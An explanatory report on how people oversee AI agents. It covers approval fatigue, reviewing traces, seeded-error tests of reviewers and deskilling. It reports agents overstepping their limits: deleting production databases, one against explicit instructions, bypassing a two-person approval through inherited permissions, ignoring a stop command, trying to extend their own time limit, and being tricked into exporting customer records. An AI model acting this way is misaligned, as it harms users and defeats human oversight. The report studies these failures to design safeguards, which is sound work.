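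The plot doesn't reveal every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program would still run and the legs would still alternate in the plot, but comparing a few labels with the video would expose the shift. Before relying on a warning sign, a supervisor should therefore ask which errors wouldn't trigger it.

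Passi and Singh also discuss steering, or setting limits and giving guidance before the run. The team debated how much of the method to put in the instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent fills the gaps with its own assumptions, while very detailed ones leave the user doing much of the work. A reasonable compromise is to specify the steps that determine whether the result is valid, such as averaging the data for each fly first, and leave the rest to the agent.

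### How approval fatigue develops

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it arises when a coding agent asks before running commands or changing files. It typically develops like this:

1. The agent asks about almost everything, and most of its requests are harmless.
2. The user approves dozens of them without any bad result, and learns that reading them rarely changes the answer.
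3. The user starts to approve familiar-looking requests without reading them.
4. To save time, the user tells the agent to stop asking about some commands, or about all of them.
5. When a dangerous action comes up, the user either approves it out of habit or never sees a request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most permission requests probably deserve approval, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are fatigued. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

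Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Their attention probably declined, though hasty testers may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. But fatigue can't explain all the misses, because most testers missed the command even when they had seen few requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product: an automated check now replaces most requests. That check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People caught only six commands that it missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%.

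Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This helps only if the approval request makes the danger much easier to see than it was for the testers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval requests were uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

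*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better approval requests help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

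Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
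| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Extra information seems to have helped, but the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two designs could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took 33 seconds per request, about twice as long as with the short description. At that rate, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, so detailed requests are practical only if there are few of them.

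Users can reduce the number of approval requests by approving a whole plan, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among existing strategies. But the agent may depart from the plan later. Users can also reduce requests by writing standing rules about what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of agent actions.

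In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that users' rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or using an automated reviewer. When the agent asked, people approved most of the overreaching actions. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Someone who has approved 30 file changes in a row may just be tired of reading them.

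### Whether experienced users stop supervising

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

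Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving each action. That is plausible, so a fall in approvals isn't enough to show neglect. A developer who watches the test results and stops the agent when they get worse may supervise it better than one who approves every command without reading it.

The figures don't show that most experienced users do this. Users who approve each action can redirect the agent by refusing a request. With automatic approval, they have to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if users were paying less attention overall. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten.

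Users' reasons for interrupting are mixed too. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions users failed to stop.

The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are useful because they don't depend on someone watching the agent. But an agent that has misunderstood the task without any sign of uncertainty probably won't ask.

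### What people miss in a trace

A supervisor who leaves the agent running and comes back later has to rely on its trace, the record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

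In the first study, participants used an agent that browses the web and lists its steps, with summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

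Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The comparison is rough, because each summary came with different tasks. The list took almost nine minutes to review on average, compared with six and a half for the others.

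For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
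| Average confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. The new display therefore did not help people catch more errors, but it left them more confident about the ones they missed. With so few participants, the sizes of the time saving and the rise in confidence are very uncertain.

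Part of the confidence may have come from the green ticks that marked requirements as completed. The researchers based these ticks on the agent's own trace, so a requirement wrongly recorded there as met still got a tick. Ticks based on a separate check would be better evidence.

Listing the agent's assumptions still seems useful, especially before it starts. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the ticket price, and only two participants in the first study noticed. A user who saw that assumption before the run could correct it in a few words.

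### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The production database holds the live data that customers depend on. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

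The agent used an access token, a digital key to PocketOS's account with the cloud provider Railway. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the token was meant for managing web domains but also let its holder delete production data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway let a single command erase the data without confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live database.

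Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS had started rebuilding its records by hand before Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) adds that Railway then broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

Watching the run would hardly have helped, because the whole deletion took less than 16 seconds. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically took that long to answer even the shortest request. Other safeguards could have limited the harm.

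| Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A token that works only for domains or staging | Railway refuses the command |
| Confirmation by a person before any production data is deleted | Someone has a chance to stop it, if the request names the live database |
| A 48-hour delay before the deletion becomes final | PocketOS cancels the deletion |
| A recent backup in a separate account that the agent can't reach | PocketOS restores the data and loses only the latest changes |

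The narrow token would have been the best protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger. The separate backup would have been the next best, since it also protects against mistakes by employees and faults at the provider. A confirmation step is weaker, given how often the testers approved dangerous commands.

Agents can violate written instructions, so they also need technical limits. In July 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's production database even though the founder had told it to make no changes. An agent can also get around an approval rule by using someone else's access. Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions, bypassed the usual two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

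### When decisions come faster than people can review them

A fast pace limits how well a person can review actions, even when they formally approve every one. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military system made by Palantir that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds.

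The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. One team working around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each of the 1,000 targets, while a hundred teams working in parallel would have had almost two and a half hours. Staff could also have reviewed some targets before the war began. To judge the review, an investigator would need to know how many people took part, how long they spent and what evidence they checked.

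One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

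Over-reliance on AI is therefore an allegation here, and the other reported causes would need different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer could have studied the file for an hour and still approved the strike, so somebody would have had to obtain newer information. If officials ignored warnings, the information was already available and they failed to act on it. Amodei's statement about the final decision doesn't settle whether over-reliance was a cause, because the person making that decision may have had only a nominal role.

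### Setting up a run

Two recent taxonomies of agent failures help explain why most safeguards must be in place before the agent starts. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. The most commonly reported was continuing to run without making progress (15% of reported failures), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13%). These percentages reflect what people complain about online, which may differ from how often each failure happens.

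Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who generally expected the kinds of failure they rated as more serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice. Watching an agent is therefore likely to be least effective at catching the most serious failures.

Wang and colleagues identified 12 kinds of failure in 695 publicly reported incidents. In 60 of them, the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect. Of those 60, 54 involved highly autonomous agents. Public reports probably over-represent severe cases, but the pattern fits what happened at PocketOS.

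Suppose a company wants an agent to remove duplicates from a list of 20,000 customers and expects to find about 300. It could set up the run as follows.

1. Limit the agent's access. The agent gets a copy of the list and an account that can't open the live database, the backups or the company's email. It also can't change its own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system for running scientific computing with agents, lets them edit files in the user's project folders freely but makes them ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly to protect those settings.

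2. Require approval only for costly or irreversible actions. The agent can merge records in the copy without asking, but a person has to approve replacing the live list. The request should say how many customers will disappear and show some examples. There may be few such requests, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. That estimate came from a model judging each action separately, so it could miss harm that builds up over several steps.

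3. Review the agent's assumptions before the run. The company asks how the agent will decide that two records belong to the same person. If the answer is "the same email address", the agent will merge couples who share one. Mittal and colleagues suggest a dry run, in which the agent previews the work without carrying it out. Here, the agent could list the merges it would make among the first 500 customers.

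4. Set stopping conditions. The run ends if the agent removes more than 400 records or makes no progress for 20 minutes. Separate software should enforce these limits, because an agent may be able to change a limit it can edit. Passi and Singh recall that a research agent called The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit when its experiments ran too long. The company should also test the stop button. Wang and colleagues describe a Meta director who told an agent to stop deleting her emails, but it carried on until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then she had lost more than 200.

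5. Keep the actions reversible. The agent marks duplicates as inactive, and the company keeps the old list for 30 days. Someone should practise restoring it before the run, because a backup may turn out to be incomplete. An "undo" feature may not cover every command either. Google's coding agent Antigravity erased a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and most attempts to recover the files failed.

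Restoring a backup can recover deleted data but can't undo a disclosure. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which someone tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, with no approval step to prevent it. If an agent handles private data, it is safest to block it from sending anything outside the organisation. If the task requires sending data, a person should check the recipient and the contents each time.

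## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A company can test whether reviewers notice an AI agent's mistakes by planting known errors in the work they check and counting how many they catch. Without such a test, it may still not know how well they catch mistakes, even after restricting the agent's access and training the reviewers. The figures that review software already collects don't measure this.

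### Figures that look like evidence

As the expense-claims example showed, an approval rate doesn't separate right decisions from wrong ones. The override rate is also ambiguous, since it can fall because the agent makes fewer errors or because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a reviewer overrides ten of an agent's 500 outputs in January and four of 500 in June, and each override corrects a real error. If the agent made 20 errors in January and eight in June, the reviewer caught half of them both times. If it made 20 in both months, the catch rate fell from 50% to 20%.

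Neither logged hours nor confidence reliably shows whether a reviewer catches errors. Logged hours show only that someone had the work open, and people who miss an error can be nearly as sure of the work as people who fix it, as in the programming study described earlier.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest more informative warning signs. A reviewer may spend less time on each item while approving just as many, take no longer over complex work than over simple work, or stop asking for information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect but indirect. Reviewers also get faster with practice, and one who knows about the timer can leave a file open without reading it. Gaming the timer in this way is an example of Goodhart's law: when an organisation judges people by a measure, they start trying to score well on it instead of doing what it was meant to encourage.

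### Long sessions and rare errors

Attention tends to decline when people watch for something that rarely happens. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who showed in the 1940s that people detected fewer brief signals after the first half hour. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that the decline typically starts within 15 minutes, or after as little as eight in demanding tasks. Experience may not prevent it. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites research in which trained lifeguards became much worse at spotting a drowning swimmer within ten minutes.

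Evidence from airports is more mixed. EU rules limit staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, but Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline over 60 minutes in a simulation. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to an hour. Their detection got worse during a session only when they had to inspect bags quickly. An earlier airport study found the same pattern. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, they detected 94% of test threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

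The field study's result suggests that someone who reviews an agent's work should worry about the pace of the queue as well as the length of the session. It doesn't show that a full hour is safe for everyone, because the screeners could stop when they felt tired and their sessions averaged 35 minutes.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main cause is a shift in the decision threshold. After many harmless items, people want stronger evidence before they call something a target. They may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists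 and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices.

A more reliable agent is likely to make both problems worse. Its errors are rarer, so reviewers go longer without finding anything to keep them alert. Dissanayake and colleagues also note that reliable performance leads people to monitor less.

A better agent can leave fewer errors in the final work even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If the rates in Wolfe's experiment applied to 1,000 outputs from each agent, reviewers would miss 35 of a very poor agent's 500 errors and three of a good agent's ten, so their catch rate would fall from 93% to 70%. A company that measured the catch rate with the poor agent and then switched to the good one would overestimate the share of errors its reviewers now catch.

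The exact percentages probably won't apply to reports or code, because most of these experiments used letters or images. But agents' errors can easily be rare enough for the effect to matter. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites language-model clinical summaries with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

### Planting errors

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The first job is to choose errors that resemble the agent's own. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, offers some good models:

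- a figure from the wrong period
- a year-to-date figure in place of a quarterly one
- another company's figure
- two digits in the wrong order
- a ratio with the wrong numerator.

All of these can look plausible until the reviewer checks the source.

The set should also include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions. Spreading the errors through each document also helps, as *To Err Is Human* (2025) did with 90 mistakes in text, formulas, tables and cross-references. Otherwise a reviewer who reads only the first few pages carefully could score well.

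Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. Somebody outside the review team, such as a quality manager, can alter copies of real outputs and keep a list of the changes. The copies need the same format and time stamps as everything else in the queue, or reviewers will recognise them.

The planted errors must not reach customers. Software should hold every altered item until the manager restores the correct version, whether or not the reviewer caught the error. Airport staff took a similar precaution in the field study by Buser and colleagues, rescreening every bag that had carried a fake threat. If approval triggers an action, such as a payment, the test also needs an account that can't move real money.

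Suppose a company plants 40 errors in a month's reports and its reviewers catch 26, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50% to 78%, but the results by error type already suggest which types reviewers tend to miss.

| Type of error | Seeded | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 10 | 9 |
| Outdated figure | 10 | 8 |
| Source that does not support the claim | 10 | 6 |
| Missing information | 10 | 3 |

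The reviewers seem to check figures well but overlook omissions. Ten errors of each type are too few to estimate catch rates precisely. Catching three out of ten is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 60%. The company should also count the sound outputs that reviewers wrongly changed, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors.

The test can also be used to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 13 real errors in the same reports, and those were 65% of the total, the reports contained about 20 and the reviewers missed about 7. Using the two ends of the confidence interval in place of 65% gives a range of 4 to 13 missed errors.

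This works only if the seeded errors were as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewers caught only 40% of the real errors, they missed about 20. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the errors seeded in the psychology papers compare with those in real papers. An organisation can reduce this problem by reusing the agent's past errors, especially those that were discovered late. If it used only errors that reviewers had caught, the test would be too easy.

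### Estimating missed errors without planting any

When two people review the same work independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so the second list probably contains about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain.

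This estimate is too low if the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the work also contains ten omissions that neither person would notice. The true total is then 30 and 14 errors remain, but the two lists are the same as before. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment in which the second person tended to miss the same targets as the first.

An organisation can also audit a random sample of approved work. If an auditor checks 300 cases and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 1% the chance of drawing 300 sound cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. There could still be up to about 100 errors among 10,000 approved cases. For other sample sizes with no errors found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked.

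Auditors miss errors too. If this auditor catches 65% of them, the limit rises to about 1.5%. A clean audit could mean that the reviewers are good at catching errors, or that the agent may have made hardly any for them to catch. A seeded-error test can distinguish between these explanations.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording how severe each defect is and whether it was found during review, between review and use, or after the work was in use. The number of defects found after review is the minimum number that reviewers missed.

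### Fake threats at airports

Airport security has the best-documented tests that plant errors for reviewers to catch. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners get immediate feedback on whether they found it. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

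The fakes may improve detection as well as measure it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for the rare-target problem. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added planted targets to a task in which students searched for letters. In one experiment, the students found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without planted ones, and raised no more false alarms. But in another, students got no better at finding a type of target that the researchers never planted. A company that plants only wrong figures might therefore make its reviewers better at catching wrong figures but not other errors. The experiments also used many planted targets,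 with 50 for every 150 real items in the second of these.

Screeners at one airport detected 88% of the fake images, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how well people detect real threats. When 51 of the airport's screeners rated 600 of these images, 34% came out as unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Among loose items in a tray, 65% of the fakes were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those inside bags. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the fakes also do better on a separate certification test.

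Undercover tests in the United States gave much worse results. In 2015, government auditors without special training got weapons and fake explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Not to Red Team*. Good Morning America reported that the results of the next round, in 2017, were better but still poor. These results aren't comparable with the 88%, partly because an undercover test covers the whole checkpoint, including its equipment and body searches, while the fake images test only the person at the screen.

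*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar end-to-end test for companies that use AI monitors to flag agents' suspicious actions for human review. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and count how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. It would also time each stage from the agent's action to the repair, because too many flags can delay the review of a correct warning. Nobody had yet published such a test of the human reviewers.

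Who runs the test matters. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that screeners did worse when the agency in charge of airport screening hired a contractor to repeat its undercover tests at 40 airports than they had in tests by local staff. This may be partly because local managers had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The agency's data on fake images also had gaps. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent in no data, often because the software didn't work on new machines or nobody had uploaded the results by hand.

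### Second readers in radiology

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, as is usual in Europe, and a third decides if they disagree. This protects patients and also produces the two lists of findings needed to estimate how many cancers both readers missed.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader. Volunteers searched images for letters or blurred discs, which stood in for tumours. Either two people searched each image, or one person searched it and also saw many extra images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The planted targets led people to find more real targets but also to raise more false alarms. There was no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling images with targets from those without, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical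 trial. Each experiment had only 14 initial searchers, none of them working as radiologists, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Becker and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on whether second readers reduce misses of rare targets, and warn that the cost may be prohibitive.

### Trust and cost

Reviewers may reasonably object to an employer who plants errors in their work to test them. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of monitoring workplace surveillance, and warn that an employer could later use the data to judge people's performance. A reviewer who fears for their job may start flagging everything, which raises both the catch rate and the number of false overrides.

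Being open with reviewers about the test helps, and it needn't spoil the results. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists, and the volunteers still found more real targets. An employer can also begin with team-wide results and agree in advance how it will use individual scores.

How long the test takes depends mostly on how long it takes to create good errors. Suppose a bank's analysts review 2,000 payment alerts a month at six minutes each, a total of 200 hours. Reviewing 40 seeded alerts adds four hours, and preparing them at half an hour each adds another 20. The test then takes 24 hours, or 12% of the time the analysts spend on a month's alerts, which is a lot to add every month but not once or twice a year.

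### What to change after a poor result

It helps to know whether reviewers missed an error because they didn't look at it or because they looked but didn't recognise it. Becker and colleagues used eye tracking to tell the two apart. Planting targets reduced the share of real targets that people missed without looking at them from 17.8% to 12.5%, but made no clear difference to the share they looked at and didn't recognise. A company can roughly tell the two apart by recording whether the reviewer opened the source behind a wrong figure.

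If reviewers didn't look, the workload is the first thing to change. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught a third of the seeded errors when it could look up only one figure per brief, and all of them when it could look up nine. That result isn't direct evidence about people, but a person with two minutes per report faces a similar limit. Better tools can also help, for example by showing each figure next to its source. A compulsory waiting time is less promising, since forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe's experiments.

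If misses cluster late in a session, the company should shorten sessions or rotate reviewers between tasks. Telling people to concentrate is unlikely to work. Mackworth found that urging had no effect, while a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.

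If reviewers looked at the error and didn't recognise it, they need training, or the work needs a different reviewer. Small samples are a poor basis for that decision. A reviewer who catches five of ten errors could easily be as good as one who catches eight.

The company then has to repeat the test with new errors. About 40 errors per round are enough to detect an increase in the share of errors caught from 65% to 90% most of the time, but detecting an increase from 65% to 80% takes about 140 per round.

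If the catch rate stays low, the company should stop counting review as a safeguard for that type of error. In the example, reviewers caught only three of ten omissions. Before the agent starts, someone could list the points each report must cover, so that a reviewer can check for each one. If that fails too, the company can drop the review where a missed error costs less than the review itself. Where a missed error could do serious harm, a person should do that part of the work instead of the agent.

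## Keeping the skills that checking depends on

A reviewer who does well on a seeded-error test this year may do worse in three years, because the agent now does the work that taught the reviewer to recognize errors. This loss of ability through disuse is called deskilling. Engineers worried about it long before AI agents existed, but the evidence that AI causes it is mixed.

### Bainbridge's argument

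Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stepped in when something went wrong. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.
2. The routine work disappears, and the operator's practice disappears with it. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing the result.
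3. The operator now mostly watches, and takes over only when the automatic system fails.
4. A failure usually means that conditions are unusual. The operator therefore needs more skill than before, but has had less practice.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while one who is out of practice may repeatedly overshoot and overcorrect without knowing whether the plant or their own actions are at fault. Operators who ran plants by hand also used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that understanding, and neither does a developer who steps in after an agent has changed 40 files.

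A company may not notice for years that its staff are losing the skills needed to check an automated system. The first people to monitor an automated plant had learned the work by doing it, but Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Some of this matters less for office work. A plant operator may have minutes to act, but someone reviewing a report can usually spend an afternoon relearning a method, so losing speed is a minor problem. It is serious, though, if reviewers lose the knowledge that makes an error stand out, because they won't know that there is anything to relearn.

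### The argument applied to agents

Mitchell and colleagues describe the modern version of this problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves plans and skims summaries has fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, and gradually gets worse at both. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility of a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, though they have not measured it. Developers train models partly on people's approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may produce agents whose work is even easier to skim.

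Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is still running, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that people need skill to use an explanation, and that no screen design makes up for an exhausting shift. The third is that well-aligned AI will not need supervision. They reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on people's preferences also rewards answers that are merely agreeable and confident.

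The reply about search engines is the weakest because it shows that supervising an agent is hard, but not that it makes people less skilled. As evidence of lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on measurements of brain activity in people writing essays, which are far from a test of professional skill.

### Three effects that look alike

Poor work without AI can have different causes, which need different evidence and different remedies.

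| Effect | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A lawyer who used to draft contracts can no longer tell when a clause is missing | Unassisted work by people who have used AI, compared with that of similar people who have not, over the same period |
| Never acquiring it | A trainee who has only edited AI drafts never learns which clauses matter | Learners who train with or without AI at random, then take a test without it, preferably months later |
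| Trying less while the tool is present | A lawyer who could find the gap doesn't look, because the agent usually does | Work with the tool switched on or off at random, and a check on whether performance recovers soon after it goes |

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, notes that the remedy for a lost skill is in principle simply to resume practice. The loss can also be seen, because the person now fails a test they once passed. That comparison isn't possible for a trainee who never learned the skill, because they have no earlier score.

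Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give a formal definition of what a study of deskilling should measure. They call it the skilling effect:

skilling effect = average result without AI, after using it until now − average result without AI, after never using it.

A negative value means that people do worse for having used AI. The proposed way to measure it is to randomly assign some people to have AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at different dates. Such designs are rare. Of the 274 randomised trials reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people change as they keep using a system.

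A negative skilling effect could come from either lost skill or reduced effort. Tracking people's performance for some weeks after they lose access to the AI would help distinguish the two, because effort can return at once but a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, whether the AI was used depended on the date of the examination.

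In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI was responsible, because it measures any effect of the AI together with everything else that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues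 had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas.

The clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which may be partly regression to the mean, since unusually good periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A comparison with similar clinics without AI would have helped. If their rates had fallen by four points that winter, the AI would explain only two of the six points.

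Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to looking less carefully, because they were still using the AI on other days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

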